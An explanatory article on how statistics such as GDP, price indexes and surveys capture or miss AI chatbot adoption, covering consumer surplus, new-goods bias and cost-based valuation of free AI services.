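# Measuring AI adoption when chatbots replace activities that statistics track

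## What chatbot use does to the statistics meant to track it

AI adoption is the share of people or firms that use artificial intelligence at all in a stated period. Since ChatGPT popularized AI chatbots in late 2022, governments, polling firms and technology companies have tried to measure adoption and its economic effects. They use price indexes, national accounts, surveys, time diaries, web traffic and the chatbots' own logs. Statisticians designed most of these measures to track purchases, paid work or visits to web pages, which chatbots often replace. Displacement is AI use that replaces an activity a statistic records. Where displacement is common, heavier use of AI can leave a statistic flat or even lower it.

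### One household in five statistics

Suppose a family pays $200 a month for a tutor to help a child with mathematics and $30 a month for a service that translates letters from relatives abroad. The family then replaces both with a free chatbot, which also answers most of the questions the parents used to type into a search engine.

Consumer spending on tutoring and translation falls by $230 a month. Both count toward gross domestic product (GDP), which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis defines as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. One way to calculate GDP is to add up sales to final users (consumer purchases, investment, government spending and exports) and subtract imports. The effect on GDP therefore depends on what the family does with the $230. If it spends the money on restaurant meals, the restaurant gains what the tutor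 and translators lost. If it buys imported shoes, most of the money is subtracted as imports. If it saves the money, GDP holds steady only if someone else borrows and invests it. The effect also depends on the tutor, who may find another pupil or may be idle for some months. GDP can fall as a result of the switch, but it doesn't have to. In every case, GDP excludes the chatbot's mathematics lessons because nobody bought them.

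The search company sells fewer advertisements when the family searches less. An advertisement is an intermediate input, something one business buys from another to produce something else. BEA subtracts such inputs to avoid counting the same output twice, just as it subtracts the value of tires from a car plant's output. If a shoe shop spends $5 less on search advertising and sells as many shoes as before, the search company's value added falls by $5, the shop's rises by $5, and GDP stays the same.

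Page views also fall, both at the search engine and at the dictionaries and homework sites where it used to send the family. An analyst who saw only web traffic would conclude that interest in school mathematics was shrinking, even though the child may be asking more questions than ever. Other sites may gain some of the lost views. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of internet browsing, models AI as a tool that speeds up online chores, and gives an example in which the household uses the time saved to browse for pleasure.

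If the tutor stops working, the tutor's paid hours leave the labor statistics together with the tutor's output. Labor productivity is output per hour of paid work, so the national figure falls if the tutor produced more per hour than the average worker and rises if the tutor produced less. The parents now do part of the tutor's job by choosing exercises, typing in questions and checking that the child has not simply copied the answers. Economists call this unpaid work home production. It falls outside the production boundary, the rule for which activities count as output in GDP. BEA explains that GDP excludes housework, do-it-yourself projects and care of family members partly because they have limited impact on the rest of the economy and partly because including them would make GDP less useful for following the business cycle.

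Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, distinguish home production from leisure using the "third-party criterion", which counts an activity as production if someone else could in principle do it for you. Tutoring clearly meets this criterion. They warn that an innovation that moves work into the home can seem to reduce productivity in official statistics, because agencies measure only the market side adequately. The opposite shift raised measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s, when more women took paid jobs and sometimes paid others to do their household work.

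Last, if a pollster asks whether the family uses AI, it will say yes, and so will a neighbor who has only asked a chatbot for one recipe. A yes-or-no question measures adoption but not intensity of use, which is how much adopters use AI, in hours, tasks, messages or spending. It can also miss adoption, because people may not know they are using AI. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) makes this point about workers whose software contains AI, and the same must be true of people who read AI-written summaries above their search results. Many official surveys would not cover the family's AI use at all. The US Census Bureau's regular questions on AI go to businesses, and the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey on employment, has no questions about AI.

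### What the household gained

The missing quantity in all this is consumer surplus: what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Suppose that, with no other help to be had, the family would pay up to $260 a month for the tutor and up to $180 for the chatbot, which is worse at noticing when the child is lost. With the tutor, the family came out $60 ahead. With the chatbot it comes out $180 ahead, because the price is zero. The gain from switching is

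$$(180 - 0) - (260 - 200) = 120$$

dollars a month. The family is better off with an inferior product, while spending on tutoring has dropped by the full $200. Neither the tutor's old fee nor the $180 is the right measure of the gain, and anyone who tries to put a dollar value on chatbots has to deal with this, because some of what people get from a chatbot they were already getting from something else. The sum also leaves out the tutor, whose loss may offset part of it.

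In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect this pattern to continue as AI spreads. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately by urgency, or speeds up legal services, recorded output may fall while outcomes stay as good or improve. They call this "output-saving technical change", a term from earlier work on the free internet. They add that total output may eventually rise as people and money move to other uses, and that the gap between welfare and measured output may be temporary.

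### Four ways for use to escape measurement

The most obvious problem is that consumer spending statistics count payments for chatbots but not free use. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans of $30 a month or less. When use is free, there is no monetary measure of what the consumer gets, as Hulten and Nakamura observed of online information generally. Leaving out free use is a convention. BEA already imputes a rent to people who live in their own houses and a charge for bank services that customers get without a fee, so it could in principle impute a value for free chatbot use.

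A second way AI use can escape the statistics is bundling, where a company adds AI to software that people already buy. The problem is in the deflator, the price index used to convert spending into a quantity, or "real", figure. Suppose a word processor goes from $10 to $11 a month and gains a writing assistant. If statisticians treat the extra dollar as inflation, the price index rises by 10% and real output stays the same. If they judge that the assistant is worth the dollar, the index stays the same and real output rises by 10%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, that software prices have risen and that new AI features may be part of the reason. To the extent that the index doesn't adjust for those features, the statistics have recorded an improvement as inflation. If a company adds the assistant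 without raising the price, an unadjusted index misses the improvement altogether.

GDP omits unpaid work at home whether or not the chatbot used for it is free. If a family pays $20 a month for a chatbot, GDP includes the $20 but not the lessons that the parents produce with it. The scope for households to replace paid services with their own work has grown. By Coyle and colleagues' count, eight kinds of paid service with household equivalents, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, grew from about 11% of US non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Chatbots cannot mind a toddler or cook, but Google's usage data, which the researchers compare with time diaries, show people using Gemini disproportionately for education, household management and access to services such as banking.

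Finally, some chatbot use inside firms changes no transaction. A clerk might draft letters with a free chatbot in half the time and go home less tired, while the firm bills the same fee. Coyle and Poquiz argue that even large reorganizations can go unrecorded in this way, and they compare this to the arrival of steam power. If tables of what industries bought from one another had existed then, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system.

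Corrado (2025), in a *Review of "Making AI Count"*, thinks this is too pessimistic and expects total factor productivity to reflect the cost reductions that AI brings to an industry, as it did for earlier technologies. Total factor productivity is the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in labor and capital. Corrado's argument seems right for firms that turn the saved time into lower costs or more output, but it doesn't cover the clerk who keeps the saved time, or letters that improve while the fee stays the same.

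### The official agenda

Statisticians have begun to address some of these problems. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard that national statisticians follow, makes AI a distinct type of software. Corrado judges the category "next to useless" for seeing AI in the accounts, because companies have folded AI into products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. But this bundling also gives price researchers a chance to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's price. In the United States, the Census Bureau planned a question on AI expenses for the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The answers will be slow to arrive, because according to Goldschlag, only the survey's 2023 data were out as of mid-2026.

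In Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson trace the undercount to three causes. Accountants book most of what firms spend on building datasets, prompt libraries and new routines as a current expense, when it is really investment. Price indexes for software miss improvements in quality. And much of the value of digital services never passes through a priced transaction. As a quick remedy, they propose a Generative AI Intensity Index, to which AI companies would report how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) their systems process, by industry and region. This would be far quicker than a survey and would show how heavily AI is used. But a model that reasons at length before it answers uses many more tokens on the same question, so the index could rise while people did nothing new.

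For the longer run, Brookings, much like Coyle and Poquiz, wants data on what AI services firms buy, surveys of tasks as well as jobs, and regular accounts of household production alongside GDP. The household accounts would need a new method, because existing ones value unpaid work by multiplying the hours people spend on it by a market wage. If the parents needed half as many hours to teach the same mathematics, such an account would record half as much teaching. Brookings also asks for a tally of harms that GDP misses, such as new opportunities for hackers and the losses of writers and artists whose work trained the models.

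Efforts to measure AI use have so far put businesses ahead of households. A 2025 American Economic Association working session on measuring AI covered business applications and excluded non-work use. Congress has directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including jobs lost and created, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. If a family replaced a tutor with a chatbot, such data would show at most a drop in the tutor's work.

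### Use, worth and capability

People who talk about "AI adoption" may mean how many people use AI and how much, what the use is worth to them, or what the systems can do. By the first measure, the family is one adopter that asks perhaps forty questions a week. By the second, the tutoring half of its switch is worth $120 a month to it. Neither figure measures capability, since a system that explains fractions to a ten-year-old may also be able to write software or prove new theorems. Use also has more than one dimension. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption at work "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. Whether any of these measures is a good one depends on the question one wants answered, as Wolfers (2026) says of GDP in *GDP Doesn't Count Love*.

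One such question is about timelines: forecasts of when AI will reach stated milestones, such as automating AI research or most paid work. These forecasts are mainly about capability, but forecasters have some decent reasons to look also at diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy in both adoption and intensity. Test scores are hard to translate into productivity in real workplaces, as Carollo and colleagues acknowledge, and wide use is at least evidence that the tools do something people want. Use also contributes to further progress. Current and expected demand drives data center construction, and consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. Egan and colleagues add that consumers may matter especially for improving the models, because AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data. Some milestones also require diffusion, since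 AI cannot be doing most paid work until most employers have adopted it.

However, steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics (Coyle, 2025, *Measuring AI's economic impact*), so a flat line in the national accounts is weak evidence that little is happening. Milestones also differ in how widely AI must be adopted to reach them. Automating AI research would require a handful of laboratories to adopt the tools, but no households.

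## New goods and the bias they cause in price indexes

To turn spending into real output, statisticians divide it by a price index, which compares what the same goods cost at two dates. Write $p_0$ and $q_0$ for prices and quantities in the first year and $p_1$ for prices in the second. One common formula, the Laspeyres index, is

$$P = \frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0}$$

The Laspeyres index divides the cost of the first year's purchases at second-year prices by their cost at first-year prices. A good that went on sale between the two years has a first-year quantity of zero ($q_0 = 0$), so its price has no effect on the index. Using the second year's purchases instead doesn't help, because the formula then needs a first-year price for the good, which doesn't exist.

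Statisticians add a new good to the basket some time after its launch and follow its price from then on. They pick up later price cuts but not what buyers gained when the good first appeared. Economists call this error new-goods bias. It makes inflation look too high and real growth too low. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) left mobile phones out of the consumer price index (CPI) for 15 years after their launch (Hausman, 2003, *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*).

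### The price at which nobody buys

The British economist John Hicks proposed a remedy in 1940, which is the starting point of *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022). For the year before the good existed, the statistician fills in its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. That price is consistent with the fact that nobody bought the good that year.

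Suppose a household spends $100 a month, including $20 on a new video-call service, which it uses for ten hours at $2 an hour. No other price has changed. At $5 an hour the household would not make any calls, so $5 is its reservation price. An ordinary index records no change in the cost of living. If the index instead uses the reservation price for the period before the service existed, as Hicks proposed, this month's shopping would have cost $80 + (10 × $5) = $130 then. It costs $100 now, a fall of 23%. This overstates the fall, because only the first few minutes of calls are worth close to $5 an hour to the household. The Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the results from the old and new baskets, gives a fall of about 12%.

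The household's demand curve (the starred line) shows where the gain comes from:

```
price per hour
$5 |*
$4 |   *
$3 | A     *
$2 |----------*
$1 | B        |  *
$0 +----------+------*
    0         10       hours per month
```

Rectangle B is the $20 that the household pays, which GDP includes. Triangle A is the consumer surplus, ½ × ($5 − $2) × 10 = $15 a month, which an ordinary index leaves out. Nobody observes the $5, so economists have to estimate it by drawing a demand curve from what people bought at prices they really faced and extending it to higher prices, where there are few data or none.

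### Hausman's triangle and Feenstra's shares

Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, proposed a shortcut that avoids estimating the whole curve. It takes the slope of demand at the current price and extends it as a straight line, which gives

$$\text{surplus} \approx \frac{0.5 \times \text{spending}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. In the video-call example the elasticity is ⅔ and the formula returns the correct $15. A good with close substitutes has a high elasticity and so a small surplus. Most demand curves get steeper as the price rises, and for those the straight line gives a lower bound.

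More than 40 million Americans subscribed to mobile phone service at the end of 1996 and paid an average of $48.84 a month, or about $24 billion a year in total, according to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*. The formula gives a surplus of $24 billion a year if the elasticity was 0.5 and $12 billion if it was 1. Hausman's estimates were well above both, at more than $50 billion for 1994 and $111 billion for 1999. The official price index for telecommunications rose by 1.02% a year from 1988, but Hausman calculated in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* that it would have fallen by 1.28% a year if it had included mobile service.

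Ordinary products can also bring large gains. In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, Hausman estimated that the reservation price of Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989, was about twice its actual price. The CPI for cereal could therefore be about 25% too high because it neglects new brands, or 20% after allowing for imperfect competition. Some economists find this hard to believe of a cereal that differs only slightly from existing ones. Hausman replies that companies spend tens of millions of dollars on a launch, and can only expect to earn this back if buyers don't regard the product as interchangeable with what they had. This is a good argument for cereal, but it infers value to buyers from the seller's expected profits, so it is of little use for a product that the seller gives away.

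Robert Feenstra's correction does without the reservation price altogether. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, applied it to six kinds of goods that the United States imports. It starts from the share of spending that still goes to continuing goods, those on sale in both periods. If new products take a large share away from them, the new products must be worth having. The corrected index is

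$$P = P_{\text{continuing}} \times \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{1/(\sigma - 1)}$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the continuing goods' shares of spending in the first and second periods, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily people swap one good for another. Suppose that a new good takes 10% of spending, nothing disappears, and $\sigma$ is 3. Then $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\lambda_1 = 0.9$, and the correction is $0.9^{1/2} \approx 0.95$, a fall of about 5% in the cost of living.

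Diewert and Feenstra calculate the gain both ways for a new good with a 10% share, as a percentage of total spending:

| Elasticity of substitution | Feenstra's correction | Hausman's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Feenstra's figures are more than twice as large because the demand curve behind them never reaches the price axis, which makes the reservation price infinite. Diewert and Feenstra admit that this "seems high". The gap can be wider in real data. For 19 varieties of frozen orange juice in one grocery store near Chicago, they found that Feenstra's model gave gains about six times those from a more flexible model, mainly because estimated demand for the new varieties was about three times as elastic in the flexible model. The results differed this much even with complete price and sales records, so there is little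 reason to expect precise estimates for chatbots.

### Why the corrections fail for free goods

If the video calls become free, the household talks for almost 17 hours a month, and the surplus nearly triples to about $42 as triangle A grows to cover the whole area under the curve. Both methods nevertheless estimate the surplus at zero because the household spends nothing on the calls. Feenstra's $\lambda_1$ returns to 1, so the correction disappears, and Hausman's formula gives 0.5 × 0 divided by the elasticity, which is zero for any positive elasticity.

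Strictly, the elasticity on a straight demand curve is also zero when the price is zero, so Hausman's formula yields 0/0. Using the slope of the curve instead of the elasticity avoids this problem. The surplus is then the square of the quantity divided by twice the number of hours lost per dollar of price increase. But estimating the slope requires data on how people respond to a price, and no such data exist for a service that has always been free. Paid chatbot plans don't provide them, because their subscribers are paying for something better than the free version.

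Researchers have to value free chatbots without a market price. They can offer people money to give up the service, which is the method behind GDP-B, a proposed supplement to GDP, or they can estimate what the service costs to provide.

### How large the bias has been

The most famous estimate concerns light. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus measured the price of a fixed amount of illumination from candles, oil lamps, gas and electric bulbs. Conventional indexes tracked the prices of fuels and lamps, and Nordhaus found that they had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Over some 190 years, that is an error of 3.6% to 3.9% a year. Light is an extreme case, and it is unusually easy to measure because a lumen is the same whether it comes from a candle or a bulb.

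For consumer prices as a whole, the error is much smaller. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists advising the US Senate, estimated that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, of which 0.6 came from new products and better quality. The BLS changed several of its methods in the following years. In 2003 David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve put the total at about 0.9 points, with roughly 0.4 from new products and quality. Brent Moulton, formerly of BEA, estimated the total at 0.85 points in 2018.

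*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Philippe Aghion and co-authors, 2019) estimates a related error. When a product disappears from shops, statisticians often assume that its quality-adjusted price would have changed like the prices of surviving products. This assumption misses the improvement if a competitor replaced the product with a better one. The paper uses Feenstra's reasoning to estimate how much growth is missed. If new businesses offer better products, surviving businesses should lose market share, and a faster loss indicates more missed growth. For US nonfarm businesses between 1983 and 2013, the paper estimates missed growth of about half a percentage point a year, mostly from hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. The missed growth did not increase much after 2005.

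### Did free digital goods hide growth after 2004?

That last result bears on an argument people now repeat about AI. US labor productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and free online maps spread during the slow years, and some economists suspected that growth had continued where the statistics could not record it. This was reasonable, because phones had replaced the cameras, road atlases and encyclopedias that people used to buy, and Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh estimated in 2012 that free internet services were adding more than $100 billion a year to US consumer surplus.

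In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson found evidence against the idea that mismeasurement explains the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, US output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. The largest published estimate of the surplus from internet-linked technologies was less than a third of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more digital technology. For mismeasurement to account for even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to grow several times as fast as recorded.

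David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf had reached a similar conclusion in 2016. They agreed that official indexes understated the improvement in computer hardware, but this had also been true before 2004. The United States made more of its own hardware then, so correcting the error raised growth more in the earlier period and made the slowdown in labor productivity larger. They argued that most of the benefit of Google searches and Facebook comes from people making better use of their free time. This benefits people without making businesses more productive, and they estimated that the gain was too small to make up for what people lost from slower market growth.

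The worry has persisted despite these replies, and IMF's *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025) warns that assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars. But the replies did establish that a bias can explain a change in growth only if the bias itself has changed, and that its size must match what it is supposed to explain. Both requirements apply to AI. The size requirement is evidence against the idea that free chatbots were already producing a boom that statistics missed in 2024. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) points out that a survey-based estimate of their value to US consumers late that year, $97 billion annually, was about a third of 1% of GDP. The point about free time also applies to AI, at least when people use a chatbot to plan a holiday or settle an argument. It applies less well when a chatbot replaces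 a paid tutor, because market output itself may then fall.

Syverson's argument about industry growth rates applies less well to AI, because researchers now find roughly the growth that looked implausible for the digital industries of 2015. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, to $219 billion, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison between countries with data on AI. The hardware argument depended on production moving abroad, whereas much of the world's leading AI development takes place in the United States.

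Quality adjustment accounts for almost all of the gap between 140% and 2,000%. For the use of AI models, rather than their training, Korinek and McKelvey sorted models into tiers by test performance and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each tier. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. The length of answers also grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. After adjusting for this, the price fell by 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year before. Statistical agencies treat declines of 20–30% a year as outliers.

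A tier of performance is AI's closest equivalent to Nordhaus's lumen, but it is a poorer unit. Users may value extra power up to some point and care much less beyond it, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) observes, so 2,000% more output need not mean 2,000% more value. There is also an error in the other direction, because Korinek and McKelvey add a new top tier to their index only in the month after it appears. This prevents the tier's high price from distorting the comparison, but it leaves even the most aggressive AI price index available with new-goods bias. The index records how fast existing abilities get cheaper and omits the gain from abilities that no model had before.

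Most AI output is an intermediate input, so a better price index for AI would mainly reassign real output from the industries that use AI to the industry that makes it. Total GDP would change only to the extent that consumers, governments or foreigners buy the AI, or that the accounts treat it as investment.

### How US statisticians price AI subscriptions

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics regards AI as software, so a household's chatbot subscription would most naturally fall under "computer software and accessories" in the CPI. The category is tiny. In 2024 the average household reported spending $27.52 on software and $3.48 on apps, while a $20-a-month chatbot plan costs $240 a year.

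*Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes how the BLS compiles its price index for these goods. The BLS uses matched models, which means it follows the price of an identical item from month to month and brings in a substitute only when the item disappears. It makes no explicit adjustment for quality. For some other goods, statisticians use hedonic adjustment, which estimates what each characteristic of a product adds to its price. Because of this adjustment, the CPI for computers could fall by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018 without an equal fall in shop prices.

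Matched models worked tolerably when software came in boxes, because a new edition forced down the price of the old one and the discount gave a rough measure of the improvement. A subscription has no old edition to discount, so the index misses any improvement that comes without a change in price. Barbarino and colleagues add that many companies charge a flat fee for AI features and pay for the computing themselves. Heavier use raises these companies' costs, and they may raise their fees in response. Customers then pay more because they consume more, but the index treats the whole increase as inflation.

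The software index had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years, but it rose by about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, or 73% at an annual rate. This hardly affected the CPI, where software and accessories make up 0.035% of the core basket (everything except food and energy). But BEA used the same index in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which supplies the deflators for consumer spending in GDP. Software and accessories have a weight of 1.2% in that index because BEA relies on sales reported by businesses rather than purchases recalled by households. The category contributed 0.66 percentage points to annualized core PCE inflation, which was 4.38%.

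AI contributed to the surge in at least one way unrelated to chatbots. The CPI category, unlike the PCE category, includes flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70% as data centers bought up memory chips. Removing flash drives lowers the CPI category's annualized increase from 73% to 52%. To adjust for better AI, Barbarino and colleagues then compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the period. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, the category's increase drops to 22%, and if half did, to about 1%.

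The exercise shows how sensitive the index is, but neither fraction is based on evidence about consumer software. If a model solves 39% more test problems in law, medicine or coding, that does not show that a family's word processor is 10% better, or how much better it is. The researchers regard the full benchmark gain as an upper bound.

BEA has since changed its method, but it did not attempt such an adjustment. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that from September 30 the deflator for consumer software would be a composite of the CPI series and two producer price indexes, which track what sellers receive. One producer index covers video-game publishing, and the other covers hosting and other computing infrastructure. Both had risen more slowly than the CPI series over the previous year, as FXStreet's *New inflation methodology,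 same-ish result* (2026) noted, so the change lowers measured inflation and raises measured real spending. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) discussed the change in the context of President Trump's demands for interest rate cuts and the firing of the BLS commissioner the year before. The mismatch over flash drives was nonetheless a real fault, and the composite reduces its effect. None of the three indexes specifically measures the price of AI services.

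Producer prices for software are no easier to interpret. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the series for software publishers' primary services stood at 102.1 in February 2026, against 100 in December 1997. Taken literally, this means prices rose only about 2% in 28 years. The series also fell by about 2% between November and February, while the consumer index was surging, although some other producer series for software rose. The Bureau's *PPI Research* lists work on quality adjustment for cloud computing and for microprocessors, which are inputs to AI. Chatbot subscriptions would need similar work, starting with deciding which of their qualities customers are paying for.

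## Counting free AI services in GDP at what they cost to provide

Statisticians value public school lessons at what they cost to provide, because governments don't sell them. The same approach can value a free chatbot without a demand curve or a reservation price. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) applied this approach to the United States in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a working paper that BEA published in June 2026 with a disclaimer that the views are not its own. The paper covers content that companies give away to advertise or market something, from newspapers and radio in 1929 to chatbots in 2025.

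### Paying with attention

Nakamura and colleagues treat free content as barter. The user pays no money but gives the company something it wants, such as personal data or time spent looking at advertisements. They record this as two sales of equal value, in which the company sells content to the user and the user sells attention and data to the company.

Their example involves a soap maker. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chatbot company spends $100 on staff and computers and earns $100 by selling advertising slots to the soap maker. The soap maker spends $400 on its own staff and machines and sells its soap for $500. Under current rules, GDP is $500, the value of the soap. The advertising slots are an intermediate input, and the chatbot's answers aren't counted.

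In the barter model, the answers are worth $100 because they cost $100 to provide. Suppose households use $60 worth and the soap maker's employees use the other $40. Households then consume $60 of chatbot services and earn $60 for their attention, so GDP rises to $560. The soap maker receives $40 of services, perhaps when a salesperson translates a customer's question, and supplies $40 of its employees' attention in return. Its inputs and output both rise by $40, so business use adds nothing to GDP directly.

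Free chatbots mostly had no advertisers in the years the paper covers. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the free version is marketing for the paid version, much as a company's website is marketing for its products. This kind of marketing has no sales figure, so they estimate its cost, largely from the pay of marketing staff. For 2022 they put all marketing by US businesses at $723 billion. This includes $124 billion for profits that companies could have made by selling their in-house work, so their "cost" is closer to a notional selling price. They deduct expenses that produce no content, such as sales staff and billing, which they put at about a quarter of the total for digital media. They also leave out any AI that customers pay for, alone or bundled with other software, because GDP already includes it.

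Dividing the content between households and businesses is harder. For digital content, the researchers use surveys from 2007 to 2016 that asked people how much of their internet time was for work. They extend the results to 2025 using other survey data and their own judgment, and apply the same method to AI. But people may well divide their chatbot use between work and personal purposes differently from their web browsing, and even payment records don't separate the two cleanly. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through personal plans. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their correction to GDP is very sensitive to this split.

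### A jump in growth after 2022

The correction has grown over time. The table shows how many percentage points free content adds to annual growth in real GDP and total factor productivity. The productivity figures cover private business and come from BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, a summary of the paper.

| Period | Real GDP | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
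| To 1995 (GDP from 1929, productivity from 1948) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

An extra 0.22 points a year for three years would leave GDP about 0.7% higher, a noticeable but modest correction. Nakamura and colleagues say their adjustments soften the recent slowdown in growth without reversing it. One reason is that they weight content by its cost. Americans spent nearly a third of their time online by 2025, but free digital content made up only about 3% of the economy.

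The productivity gain comes entirely from differences in prices. The content a company gives away has exactly the same dollar value as the attention it receives, so its value added doesn't change. But the price of digital content has fallen with the price of computing, while the price of people's attention has generally risen. In real terms, companies therefore produce much more content for each unit of attention they receive.

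The researchers think the jump after 2022 is probably due to AI. They value all free content in 2025 at $1,489 billion, including business use, but they give no figure for free AI alone or for its share of the 0.22 points. AI appears separately only as a series in their charts. Their AI category is also much broader than chatbots, because it includes content that companies make with AI, such as text for their websites. AI-created marketing content is the part they describe as growing rapidly after 2023. The 0.22 points therefore do not measure the contribution of free chatbots.

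Between 2015 and 2025, free content added 0.03 percentage points a year to GDP growth in current dollars and 0.15 points to real growth, so four-fifths of the real effect came from the price indexes used to adjust for inflation.

### Where the 41% price fall comes from

Nakamura and colleagues estimate that prices for AI content fell by 41% a year from 2022 to 2025. Prices for other digital content fell by about 8% a year from 1995 to 2017 and then stabilized. Their price index for AI content gives equal weight to a price index for cloud computing and an index for AI software. They base the software index on a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the datasets used to train AI models double in size every eight months.

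Doubling every eight months means growing by a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.83$ a year. If the price of AI software is the inverse of dataset size, it falls by 65% a year. Cloud computing prices have been roughly flat since 2016, according to the paper. The geometric mean of the two is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2.83} \times 1} \approx 0.595$$

or a fall of 40.5% a year. This is so close to the published 41% that dataset growth seems to explain the entire decline, even though it has only half the weight.

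The effect on GDP growth is roughly

$$\text{added growth} \approx s \times (g + f)$$

where $s$ is free household AI as a share of GDP, $g$ is the growth rate of that share, and $f$ is the rate at which AI prices fall relative to other prices. Both rates are continuously compounded, so a fall of 41% a year is 0.53. Suppose the share stays at 0.2% of GDP, or about $60 billion a year. Then $g$ is zero, and the result depends only on the deflator:

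| Annual fall in AI prices | Points added to GDP growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 8%, as for other digital content before 2017 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 41%, as in the working paper | 0.11 |
| 94%, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate | 0.56 |

If prices fell by 20% a year instead of 41%, the contribution would shrink by more than half, even with the same chatbots, users and costs. With prices falling by 94% a year, the method of averaging also matters, because the Fisher formula that BEA uses for GDP would give a contribution of more than 1.6 points instead of 0.56.

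Dataset size is an input and a poor measure of what users get. A model trained on twice as much text doesn't answer twice as many questions correctly. Companies often give free users a smaller model than the one trained on the most data, and they limit how much those users can ask. Dataset size is an even worse measure for AI-written marketing. The index in effect counts a dollar's worth of AI-written web pages as giving readers about 70% more each year because the models that wrote them were trained on more text.

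The error could also go the other way. Developers can improve a model without more training data, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers. Korinek and McKelvey's index, which is based on test performance, falls much faster. Nakamura and colleagues say that their estimates rest on strong assumptions about prices, and they expect the fall in AI prices to level off soon. If it does, free AI will add less to measured growth even if chatbots keep improving as fast as before.

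### A check against OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's spending gives some idea of how much of the 0.22 points could come from chatbots. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from the company's audited accounts. Cost of revenue, which includes the computing needed to run its models, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, and sales and marketing rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. The accounts as reported do not show how much of this spending went to free users. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* also combines computing for free and paying users.

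If all of this spending had gone to free use by American households, its rise from $3.8 billion to $13.2 billion would have added about 0.05 points to GDP growth in 2025 by the formula above, even with prices falling by 41%. Including everything else OpenAI spent, mostly on research, would raise this upper limit to 0.11 points. The true contribution must be far smaller, because the spending also served paying customers, businesses and people in other countries. Google, Meta and others give away chatbots too, but most of the 0.22 points probably still came from other kinds of free content, including marketing made with AI.

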